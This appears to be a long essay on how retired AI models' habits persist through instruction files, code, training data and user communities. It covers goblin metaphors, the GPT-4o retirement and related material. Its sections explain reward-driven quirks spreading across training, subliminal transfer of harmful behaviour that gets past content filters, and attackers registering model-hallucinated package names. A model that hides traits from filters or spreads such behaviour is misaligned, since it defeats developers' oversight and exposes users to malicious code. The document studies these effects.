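AI could also shape habits by determining which messages succeed. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players act as a human-resources officer and write emails about awkward situations. In one, a valued new employee has asked for a private office, and the player must refuse without dampening his enthusiasm. GPT-4o plays the recipient and then judges whether the email achieved its goal.

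Players passed in 23.5% of their attempts, while the two best models passed in 48% and 54%. The models' emails were more consistently formal and empathetic than people's. When models rewrote people's emails, they made them more formal and empathetic too, and the results often did better than emails written by people or models alone.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the verdicts of different judge models. More capable models agreed with each other more, reaching about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At that score, two judges that each passed half of the emails would still disagree on about one in four.

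Much of the disagreement between weaker and stronger models concerned tact, meaning how well an email handles the situation without saying anything that could cause trouble later. In three of the five situations, stronger models preferred more tactful emails. For example, weaker models gave high ratings to refusals that reminded the new employee of his higher salary, while stronger models tended to rate them lower.

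But more tact was not always better. For the refusal, the emails GPT-4o preferred scored between 3.2 and 3.8 out of 7 for tact. People's emails averaged 3.0, slightly below that range, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged 4.8, well above it.

These results measure models' preferences in an invented company. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that writers may adapt their style if models increasingly read, filter and evaluate workplace email, but they did not test this forecast by following employees to see whether their writing changed. Almog's experiment makes the forecast more plausible, because the freelancers changed their behaviour to suit what they thought an evaluator wanted, even though this reduced their accuracy.

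Writers could learn the preferred style from their own successes and failures, or by copying colleagues whose emails get results (payoff bias). They could also let a chatbot rewrite every message without learning the style themselves. To test whether employees had learned it, a firm could ask them to write to a human reader without help, and compare their emails with those of similar staff whose messages no model had judged.

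Retiring the judge might not reverse the change. If its successor rewards a similar degree of tact, employees, including new ones who never dealt with the old model, will have the same reason to write that way. The style could then last for years mainly because of the successor, which would have produced it even without the old model.

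## Prompts, instruction files and code that outlast the model behind them

Software teams now put many of their working rules in files that an AI agent reads whenever it starts work. A habit lasts only as long as somebody keeps it up or passes it on, but a rule in one of these files can stay in force after everyone has forgotten it. The files are part of an organization's memory, like its forms and manuals. Unlike a manual, they affect the work even when nobody consults them, because the agent's software loads them automatically.

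An instruction file is a text file in which developers describe how an AI agent should work on their project. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each session begins with an empty context, so the software gives the model the text of a file named CLAUDE.md before the developer's first request. The model usually follows the text, but nothing forces it to. Teams keep the file with their code in a version-control system, which stores every past version and gives all the developers the same copy. A new developer's agent therefore works by the team's rules even if she has never opened the file.

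Anthropic advises developers to add a line to their instruction file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, so a file that grows this way is partly a record of one model's mistakes.

### What projects write down

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and recently active public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for instruction files in October 2026. Of these projects, 26.3% had a CLAUDE.md file or an AGENTS.md file, a similar format for agents from any company. Among the 89 most popular projects, the share was 59.6%. The typical project's instructions were 818 words long, and nearly all contained rules, most often about code conventions (74.4% of projects) and how to build the software (72.6%).

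The topic figures are rough because language models sorted the statements by topic, and their broad topics matched Zarzycki's own reading of 60 statements in only 43–50% of cases. For persistence, it matters more that about 74% of the instructions came with no reason, and that only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of their instructions.

Developers do revise the files. In Zarzycki's census, 81.8% of projects had edited their instructions after creating them. Jiang and Nam (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, studied 401 projects with rules for Cursor, an AI code editor. Most kept their rules in a standard folder, and these folders had received an average of 5.7 commits (saved sets of changes). Where people had changed the rules after creating them, commits were about 16 days apart.

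Popular projects may maintain their instruction files better than most projects do. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) sampled 12,085 Cursorrules files, an older Cursor format, and found them mainly in small projects with one maintainer. If that maintainer leaves, probably nobody will know why the rules were written. The format has declined as newer ones replaced it, but its rules can carry over to another company's product. When a developer asks Claude Code to draft a CLAUDE.md file, it reads any Cursor rules in the project and includes the relevant parts.

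### Text that nobody on the project wrote

Some of the text moves between projects. Zarzycki found that 3.4% of instruction sets shared a paragraph, word for word, with the files of at least two other owners. The same guidelines on how agents should behave appeared in 32 instruction sets. Jiang and Nam report that 28.7% of the lines in their sample were duplicates, some from public collections of templates. Their figure is higher partly because they counted single lines, and two teams can easily write the same short line independently.

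Models write some of the instructions too. In Zarzycki's census, 15.8% of instruction sets had wording or headings typical of a command that drafts the file automatically, and 17.7% began with a commit that carried an AI tool's signature. A third had either of these signs, a block inserted by other software, or text shared with other projects. The share of text that models wrote is unknown, because many tools leave no trace and a signed commit does not identify which lines the model wrote.

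Developers edited instruction files that showed signs of automatic drafting about as often as other instruction files, so they did not just accept the drafts and leave them unchanged. But the drafting command looks for conventions in the existing code and writes them into the file as instructions. If an earlier model wrote much of that code, that model's habits could become the project's official rules without anyone deciding that they should.

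### A workaround that stays after its model has gone

Suppose a team's agent runs on a model that, when asked to change a long file, writes out only the changed part and replaces the rest with a note saying it is the same. Twice, someone saves the result and loses several hundred lines of code. One developer then adds "Always write out the complete file" to the shared instructions, and the problem stops. She doesn't record the reason, because everyone on the team remembers it.

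A year later the provider retires the model, and the team moves to one that can safely edit single lines. The new model still receives the old instruction to rewrite whole files. When a developer wants three lines changed in a file of 600, the agent rewrites all 600, which takes 200 times as much output and risks accidental changes to the other 597 lines. The agent seems slow but no error message appears, and the team blames the new model.

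The developer who wrote the instruction has since changed jobs. Her replacement notices it while tidying the file and wonders whether to remove it. She leaves it, because people would blame her if she deleted it and the agent then destroyed some code, while nobody notices the little time everyone loses by keeping it. Later a colleague copies the file into a new project whose members never used the old model.

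The retired model still influences behaviour in both projects, although nobody copied anything it wrote. People found a way to deal with its weakness, and they still use it now that the weakness is gone. Developers don't need to be in the habit of rewriting whole files, because the agent does it for them.

The example is invented, but developers do seem to delete old instructions less readily than new ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 individual instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded life. The chance that somebody would delete a particular instruction halved with roughly every three further commits. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why the instruction is there. In the model, the chance of deletion after a commits is approximately

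h(a) = e^(−ba) s(a),

where the first factor is the chance that somebody can still recover the reason, s(a) is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary, and b is about 0.22.

The chance of deletion shrinks so quickly that many instructions are never individually removed (74.5%, by Chakrabarti's estimate). As a rough check, an instruction that starts with a 6% chance of deletion per commit, halving about every three commits, has about a three-in-four chance of surviving indefinitely. If the chance of deletion stayed at 6%, only about one instruction in 20 would be left after 50 commits.

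That estimate leaves out wholesale rewrites, in which a single commit removes at least three quarters of a file. These rewrites accounted for 67.2% of all removed instructions. The team's leftover line is therefore most likely to go when somebody discards most of the file, including lines that still help. In the 52 files that Chakrabarti could follow through a first rewrite, growth was faster afterwards than before.

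Old instructions might also survive because they are good. Chakrabarti tested a version of this idea, in which weak instructions disappear early and stronger ones remain, but it fitted the data poorly. People also deleted their own instructions about a third more often than other people's, perhaps because they remember their own reasons better, although they may just hesitate to delete a colleague's work. The evidence is observational and doesn't identify which surviving lines were workarounds for a particular model.

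### Inheriting a file without choosing it

A new developer on the team in the example gets the instruction file by joining the project. None of the four copying biases describes this, because she doesn't compare several files, see which is most common or ask whose results are best. In the copying model, the file counts towards direct uptake, μ, as other documents do. That assumes she adopts the practice herself, although only her agent has to.

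A developer starting a new project may copy a file from a famous project (prestige bias) or from one whose agents visibly do good work (payoff bias). She usually takes the whole file, so a useless line can spread because it sits beside useful ones. Geneticists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, when a gene with no benefit becomes common because it lies close to a beneficial one.

Content bias may affect which lines survive an edit. "Always write out the complete file" sounds like professional advice, so few people would question it. If the developer had named the old model and its fault, the line would have looked out of date as soon as the team switched models. Only 8.6% of the projects in Zarzycki's census named a specific agent anywhere in their instructions.

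Other software can also add instructions. The development server of Next.js, a framework for building websites, had written a block into the instruction files of 44 projects in the census. The block warns the model that the framework may have changed since the model's training data was collected. This is also a workaround for a weakness in models, but the framework's developers know why it exists and can revise it for everyone, whereas a line copied by hand would have to be corrected separately in each project.

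### Old prompts on newer models

Changing the model while keeping the prompt can cause new errors even if the new model is better overall. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge how relevant a document is to a search. With one unchanged prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, yet it misjudged 5.7% of the items that the older model had got right, errors that the better average would hide. With a different prompt, the rate was much higher for nearly every family of models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls such cases negative flips.

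Repairing prompts after a change of model can take months. At the software company Tursio, the first move to a new model took a couple of months, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). Tursio later cut this to a couple of weeks by using a standard set of tests to find the prompts that needed rewriting. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends rechecking every prompt whenever the model changes, and notes that providers withdraw models within 12 to 18 months of general release.

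These results do not establish that leftover instructions caused the errors, since a new model will get some different items wrong with any prompt. To test this, researchers would have to run the new model on the same tasks with and without the old line. The closest studies remove whole instruction files, and their results are mixed. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes a study from ETH Zurich in which the files tended to make agents less successful and raised costs by more than 20%. That study did not isolate which features of the files were responsible. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested files from three Python projects. The files could change what the agents did, but never turned a near miss into a success. Chakrabarti cites other work in which agents finished faster in projects that had such files.

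Models follow each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grows, and the typical file in Chakrabarti's sample ended with 39. Even a leftover line that does nothing by itself could therefore make the agent more likely to miss an instruction that matters. None of these studies measured how much of the harm comes from workarounds for retired models.

### Recording why a line is there

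Programmers use comments to explain code to whoever works on it next. Chakrabarti tested whether comments would also help with prompts. One model repeatedly revised a prompt for another. It received vague reports of failures but not the exact requirements for the answers, such as a set number of paragraphs. In some runs, the reviser could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that had led to it and whether the fix had worked. Later revisers could read the comments, but the model that followed the prompt could not.

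After 51 rounds, prompts without comments had 211% more instructions than a reference set, while prompts with comments had 1.4% more. The answers met 44% of the requirements in both cases. In a shorter version of the experiment, comments taken from other tasks also kept the prompts short, but the answers met fewer requirements. Revisers apparently need the right reason for a line to know whether they can safely remove it.

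More capable models did not solve the problem by themselves. Without comments, prompts ended with 1.7 times as many instructions as the reference set when Claude Haiku 4.5 revised them, and 6.7 times as many when the stronger Claude Opus 5 did.

The requirements and the model that followed the prompts stayed the same throughout. The experiment therefore tests whether comments help people find redundant instructions, and provides less evidence about obsolete ones. Chakrabarti also tried the method on instruction files from 11 real projects, using reasons that a model had reconstructed from their histories. Other models judged how well an agent then followed the projects' instructions on sample tasks.

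| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project's own rewrite | 111 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27 | 37.5% |
| After a model trimmed the original without reasons | 105 | 37.6% |
| After a model trimmed the original with reasons | 92 | 44.2% |

Trimming the file with reasons clearly beat trimming it without them, but it beat leaving the file alone by only about two points in a small sample. The main benefit of having the reasons may therefore be to avoid deleting the wrong lines.

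The team could usefully note in a comment that the old model left out parts of long files, and that the line can be deleted once a new model edits such files correctly. Claude Code removes comments in the standard hidden format before it loads the file for the model, so these explanations don't take up space in each session. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises developers to demand a reason for every addition and removal when they ask Claude to revise the file.

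The team still has to check whether the recorded reason for an instruction applies to the new model. Each time the model changes, it could run the request that first went wrong with and without the instruction. Testing one instruction at a time can mislead, because if two instructions each prevent the same fault, it returns only when the team removes both. Checking every combination of 39 instructions would take about 550 billion tests. Comments reduce the work by showing which few instructions dealt with the same failure.

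### Naming styles in public code

Code can also preserve a model's style for future developers and models to read. For example, a programmer might name a variable max_length (snake_case) or maxLength (camelCase). *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined about a million code files from 22,074 GitHub projects linked to research papers. In the Python projects, the share of function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Models also tended to use snake_case and longer names when the researchers had them write or revise code.

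This does not show that programmers changed their habits. Xu and colleagues did not measure how much of the code was written by models, and some of the trends began before language models became common. Python's official style guide also recommends snake_case for functions, so people had another reason to use it. If, for illustration, people kept using it for 40.7% of function names and models used it for 90%, models would need to write only about 18% of the names to produce the entire rise.

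*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) studied six programming languages and found that naming styles in new projects had become more alike, with diversity falling markedly around 2023–2024 in several languages. Names were longer in projects whose commit messages mentioned a tool such as ChatGPT or Claude than in projects whose messages did not. But a message that mentions Claude might describe a feature of the software being built rather than how someone wrote the code, and many people who use AI never mention it. The study found mentions of these tools in only 0.8% of new Java projects and 6.1% of new Rust projects.

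Neither study can therefore distinguish people adopting the style from models writing the code. Unscripted conversation helped with the same problem for "delve", and the equivalent here would be code that people write without an assistant, for instance in supervised exams. If students also use longer and more uniform names in their exam code than they used to, they have probably learned the style.

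Local differences remain. In five of the six languages, even among recent projects, naming styles were more similar when the projects' owners were closer in the network of people who had worked on the same code. Collaborators may copy one another, but they also tend to work on similar problems and use the same formatting tools.

A new model may continue an old one's style when it edits existing code. Xu and colleagues gave models programming problems, sometimes with a human solution to revise. GPT-4.1's Python code scored 0.50 for similarity to the human solution when it revised that solution and 0.25 when it started from scratch, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. Some of the difference is unavoidable because revising means keeping parts of the original, but a successor revising a retired model's code would also keep parts of it. The old model's naming style could survive in that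 project even if the successor wouldn't choose it for a new one.

### A feature and a package that models invented

Models can also affect software by being wrong about it. Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation people can play back and edit. In early 2025 its founder noticed that users were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar tablature, a simple notation typed in ordinary characters. ChatGPT had been sending people to Soundslice to hear this tablature played, though the site had never supported it. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) recounts that the company considered posting disclaimers but decided to add support for it.

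ChatGPT could give each user the same false information, so the users didn't need to copy one another. Soundslice was responding to a steady flow of disappointed customers rather than copying ChatGPT directly. Holovaty had ranked such a feature near the bottom of the software he expected to write that year, so ChatGPT's error very probably explains why Soundslice built it then.

If OpenAI had corrected the error a few months earlier, the uploads would probably have dwindled and Soundslice would have had little reason to build the feature. Now that it exists, an accurate model should recommend it, and only Soundslice can remove it.

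A similar error may have put an unsafe line into a company's published instructions. For research published in March 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado asked four models how to do tens of thousands of programming tasks. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that the models recommended packages (ready-made pieces of software) that did not exist. Between 22% and 65% of the answers included an invented package, depending on the model, and some invented names came up repeatedly. An attacker could register such a name and publish malicious code under it.

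One of the names was "huggingface-cli". Lanyado registered an empty, harmless package under that name, and a second under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners. After allowing for those, Lanyado counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000, and says nobody knows how many came from AI advice. Lanyado also found the command to install the package in the public instructions for a research project at the Chinese company Alibaba.

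Whoever wrote those instructions may not have got the package name from a model. A news report in the AI Incident Database explains that people install the real huggingface-cli tool under a different package name. A person could easily make the same mistake unaided. Whatever the original source, readers who ran the command were copying Alibaba's researchers. They may have trusted the company's name, or just followed the only instructions the project offered.

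Before Lanyado registered the package, the command would have failed with an error, warning people that something was wrong. Afterwards it appeared to work. Correcting the model would stop it from recommending the package to new users, but would not change Alibaba's page or uninstall existing copies. The project's maintainers had to edit the instructions themselves, and later did. Anyone who had already copied the command into another project's setup file would have had to remove it there too.

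## OpenAI's goblin metaphors after the Nerdy personality was retired

A model's habits can also pass to the models that replace it. In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT personality called Nerdy, whose answers often compared problems to goblins. GPT-5.5 came out the following month without the personality, but it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026). OpenAI could examine training data that outsiders never see, but it mostly reported percentage increases and shares, so it is unclear how many answers mentioned goblins.

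### How a reward spread a word

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. A word used once in every 10,000 answers would still appear only 2.75 times after a 175% rise, which may explain why OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming. Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at which users were getting them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

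When a user chose the Nerdy personality, ChatGPT gave the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. This prompt instructed the model to be a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The prompt accounts for some of the goblin metaphors, but training also made the model more likely to use them.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used one score to reward answers that suited the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to get a higher score than answers to the same problem that didn't. If these words had not affected the score, the figure should have been around 50%.

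The word "goblin" first spread because it appeared alongside a playful style that OpenAI wanted. Some of the playful answers that earned high scores contained goblins, so training encouraged both the playfulness and the goblins. A useless line in an instruction file spreads in a similar way when developers copy the whole file. The model then used the word more often in its next practice answers, so there were more goblins for training to reinforce.

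OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the same weights produce every answer, so the change could spread beyond that personality. During training, goblin mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. This explains how the habit could spread widely and still look like a problem with Nerdy. For example, if mentions rose from 78 to 156 per 10,000 answers with the prompt and from one to two without it, both rates would have doubled, but few people who weren't using Nerdy would have noticed.

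In the last step, OpenAI reused the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the examples it is given. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A model can pick up the words from such examples without the Nerdy prompt or the Nerdy reward, and its own answers can then supply more examples.

Comparing answers to the same problem provides good evidence that the reward favoured creature words. It is less clear how much of the later spread came from reusing answers. Creature words might also have become more common both with and without the prompt because something else in training encouraged whimsical metaphors. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the reward, and with and without the reused answers, but it describes no such experiment.

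### Four remedies

Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March. The published shares imply a drop of about two thirds across ChatGPT, assuming that Nerdy's former users then saw goblin mentions at the ordinary rate. Anyone who stopped counting then could have concluded that retiring the personality had solved the problem.

OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause of the goblin metaphors. The old reward, the reused answers or both could therefore have led the model to use them too, even though users could never select the Nerdy personality in it.

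OpenAI used four remedies, which acted at different points.

| Remedy | What it changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the personality | Users could no longer request the style that produced most of the goblins | The tendency in models already trained |
| Removing the reward | Later training no longer favoured the words for suiting Nerdy | Old answers that could still serve as examples |
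| Filtering the training data | Later models had fewer goblins to imitate | The tendency in models already trained |
| Adding an instruction against the words | The model was less likely to use them in one product | The tendency itself, and other products |

Removing the reward was the only fix that addressed the original source of the goblin metaphors. Filtering kept one model's metaphors from passing to the next, but new ones would have kept appearing if the reward had stayed in place. Without filtering, later models would have learned the word again from old examples, even with the reward gone. Retiring the Nerdy personality removed the setting where the habit was most visible, which could have made it harder to notice.

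OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress GPT-5.5's existing habit of mentioning goblins, but this did not remove the habit from the model itself. The wording, which Willison (2026) reproduces, forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026). OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users could see the model's unsuppressed behaviour.

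Instructions in Codex don't affect ChatGPT. After reading OpenAI's explanation, a writer at TidBITS had a long conversation with ChatGPT about a presentation, and its replies included a "spreadsheet goblin", a "filesystem goblin" and several others. The writer then banned goblins in the personal instructions that ChatGPT applies to every conversation. That ban could easily remain after the model that made it necessary is gone, like leftover workarounds in software projects.

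### Who noticed the goblins

People found the goblin metaphors by reading the model's answers, whereas many other faults show up as a falling test score or an odd training statistic. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. When OpenAI later tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, employees noticed the habit immediately.

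Users also discussed the words in public. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported getting "goblin" or "gremlin" in almost every conversation. People who start such threads probably see the words more than most users do, so their reports are a poor guide to how common the words were. OpenAI already knew about the two words by then, but its staff and users both noticed the larger rise with GPT-5.4, which prompted the analysis that pointed to the Nerdy personality.

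Replies in the thread offered other explanations, including that the word was a deliberate watermark. One commenter pointed out that engineers have long blamed gremlins for unpredictable faults, and suggested that models tend to use such metaphors because they express a complicated idea in one word. That would be a content bias, and it may be why "goblin" sounded natural in technical answers. But such a bias would not explain why one personality produced two thirds of the mentions of goblins.

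Outsiders had trouble reproducing the habit on demand. For a post called *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a tester asked GPT-5.5 to name a creature beginning with G and got "giraffe" ten times out of ten. Ten open-ended questions about fantasy and adventure produced no goblins either. The tester took this as evidence that training had not caused the habit. However, the goblins mostly appeared as metaphors in explanations of other things, and neither test asked for such explanations. The samples were also small. If one answer in 100 contained a goblin, ten answers would contain none about 90% of the time.

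People had meanwhile found the instruction in Codex's published code, so a workaround meant to hide the habit in one product helped make it widely known. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the discussion that followed apparently persuaded OpenAI to explain itself.

People are much less likely to report a habit that doesn't stand out. One commenter in the thread recalled that ChatGPT had once overused "verdant", which is easier to miss than "goblin". Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in GPT-5.5's training data. Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate, so filtering by word alone would also catch legitimate uses. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly connected to what the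 situation requires. By that definition, mentioning a frog in an answer about ponds or a goblin in a fairy tale isn't a tic.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

The goblin metaphors could have spread by ordinary imitation, because the words were in the training examples. But a model can also acquire another model's preference from data that never mentions it, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Subliminal learning could make a filter for creature words less effective.

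The experiment uses a "teacher" model and a "student" model. Researchers instruct the teacher to love owls, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers containing anything other than numbers and separators, train the student on the rest, and ask the student its favourite animal. The student never sees the owl instruction. In the main experiment on GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Preferences also passed through computer code, and a teacher trained to behave harmfully passed on harmful behaviour through filtered numbers.

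The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student share a base model, meaning that both start from the same weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. An instruction to love owls shifts them in roughly the same direction whatever the request is about. The researchers estimate that shift as

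v = average over x of [h(owl instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)],

where x is a request and h is the resulting list of activations. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student from the same base model can match those numbers by learning a similar shift, which then also makes it more likely to say "owl". In a different base model, the same concept corresponds to a different direction, so imitating the numbers does not bring the owls with it.

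When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the students. They could also predict which animal preferences would transfer. For example, adding the shift for rabbits or giraffes directly to the original model did not make it favour those animals, and students did not acquire those preferences either.

Part of the hidden signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the numbers in ordinary sequences so that each appeared about as often as in the teacher's output. In versions of one small model, this alone preserved 40–92% of the transfer. A filter that looks for the word "owl" would miss this signal, though a comparison of number frequencies might catch it.

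The effect may depend on how a model is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied student models trained with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the same system prompt as in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA. A developer that retrains all of a model's weights may therefore avoid the problem.

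The experiment closest to OpenAI's goblin reward is in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026). Small models wrote numbers or invented syllables, and a judge model that preferred a particular animal scored their output. The student models received only scores from the judge, not text, yet their preferences moved towards its animal in 17 of 48 set-ups. The shifts were small, with a fairly typical one changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and the researchers detected no transfer from judges in another model family. OpenAI's reward could reinforce goblin metaphors much more easily because it could favour answers that contained the word "goblin".

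Subliminal learning may transmit the idea of an animal rather than a liking for it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with owl-loving teachers cannot distinguish the two. When Kim and Choi told the judge to love an animal, the preference transferred in five of six set-ups, and when they told it to hate the animal, there was still transfer in three. The Codex instruction names the creatures it forbids. Nobody has tested this, but if OpenAI reused answers written under that instruction to train a model with the same base, the answers might carry a faint trace of goblins even if none mentioned one.

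Student models can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found with preferences such as favourite colours. A developer that checks a new model only for mentions of goblins could therefore miss an increase in something similar.

### When a successor brings a habit back

An organization can stop following an AI's suggestion and then get the same suggestion from the next model. Suppose the office of analysts drops its table of risks and deletes the template. A new chatbot trained on the old one's answers might then suggest the table again, and managers might blame staff for returning to an old habit when they are following a new suggestion.

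In the worked example from the first section, a successor model that passed the critical weekly uptake would spread the slightly inferior layout to everyone, even if the office had completely abandoned it. The earlier decline would not prevent this, because analysts who drop a suggestion have no lasting resistance to it.

The goblin metaphors are a mild case, and there is no evidence that many people adopted them. The user who started the thread jokingly complained that ChatGPT's quirks "irritate me like a tiny chaos goblin". But Yakura and colleagues found that people do pick up other chatbot words in speech, so if a successor model kept using a less ridiculous metaphor, people could plausibly keep using it too.

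An organization that buys access to a model cannot remove a reward or filter the training data. But it can record which AI suggestions it has abandoned and why, and test each new model on the relevant tasks before staff use it. These tests should leave out any instruction that suppresses the behaviour. If a behaviour appears in one answer in 100, the organization would need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

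Wu and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced one of its models in September 2026 with a version less prone to repetition but kept the same name. They also found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI's later models still use goblin metaphors. An office that wants to know whether an abandoned habit has returned will have to check for itself, and repeat the check even when the provider has announced no change.

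## The retirement of GPT-4o and what its users kept

Thousands of people protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Some tried to recreate its manner on other models by saving their conversations, writing down how it talked and teaching one another how to make its successors sound the same. These users preserved the model's behaviour deliberately, whereas a leftover instruction can outlast a model because nobody remembers where it came from.

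### A withdrawal in stages

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. After requests from paying customers, it reversed the decision within 24 hours and gave subscribers the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the model for good about two weeks later, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

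That notice applied only to ChatGPT. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which lets them build a model into their own software.

| Date | What ended | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT for most users | The API; subscribers soon got the model back |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT conversations | The API; Custom GPTs in business, enterprise and education accounts |
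| 17 February 2026 | The API version that matched ChatGPT's | Fixed API versions from 2024 |
| 3 April 2026 | GPT-4o in those Custom GPTs | Fixed API versions |
| 23 October 2026 (scheduled) | The original API version, from May 2024 | Later fixed versions |
| 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | GPT-4o in the API | OpenAI has announced nothing further |

A Custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that somebody has set up with saved instructions. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the April date for Custom GPTs. The October date comes from *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, and the January date comes from Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) confirms that OpenAI shut down old versions of GPT-4 on 23 October.

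As of early December 2026, GPT-4o is only partly retired. One campaigner was still using it in October. Anyone who encounters its style today in an app that runs GPT-4o through the API is still being exposed to the model itself, so this isn't evidence that the style persists without it.

However, the version many campaigners remember is already gone. Wu (2026) points out in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI never published a fixed version of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT used in 2025. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024.

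Customers could easily lose track of whether GPT-4o was still available. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lists it both among the retired models and among those that an administrator can switch on.

### Attachment and disrupted work

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first protest using 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, posted by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and sorted them into ten categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described dependence on it for work; 6.3% did both. Most of the others fitted none of the categories.

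Almost half of the posts about work also expressed attachment. One creative professional called GPT-4o a partner in the business and its sudden loss a huge blow. The distinction between emotional and practical objections may not make much sense for someone like this.

Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, and runs until March 2026, six weeks after the final withdrawal. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, sorted the posts. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two reasons.

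| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal help and a history of working together | 11% |

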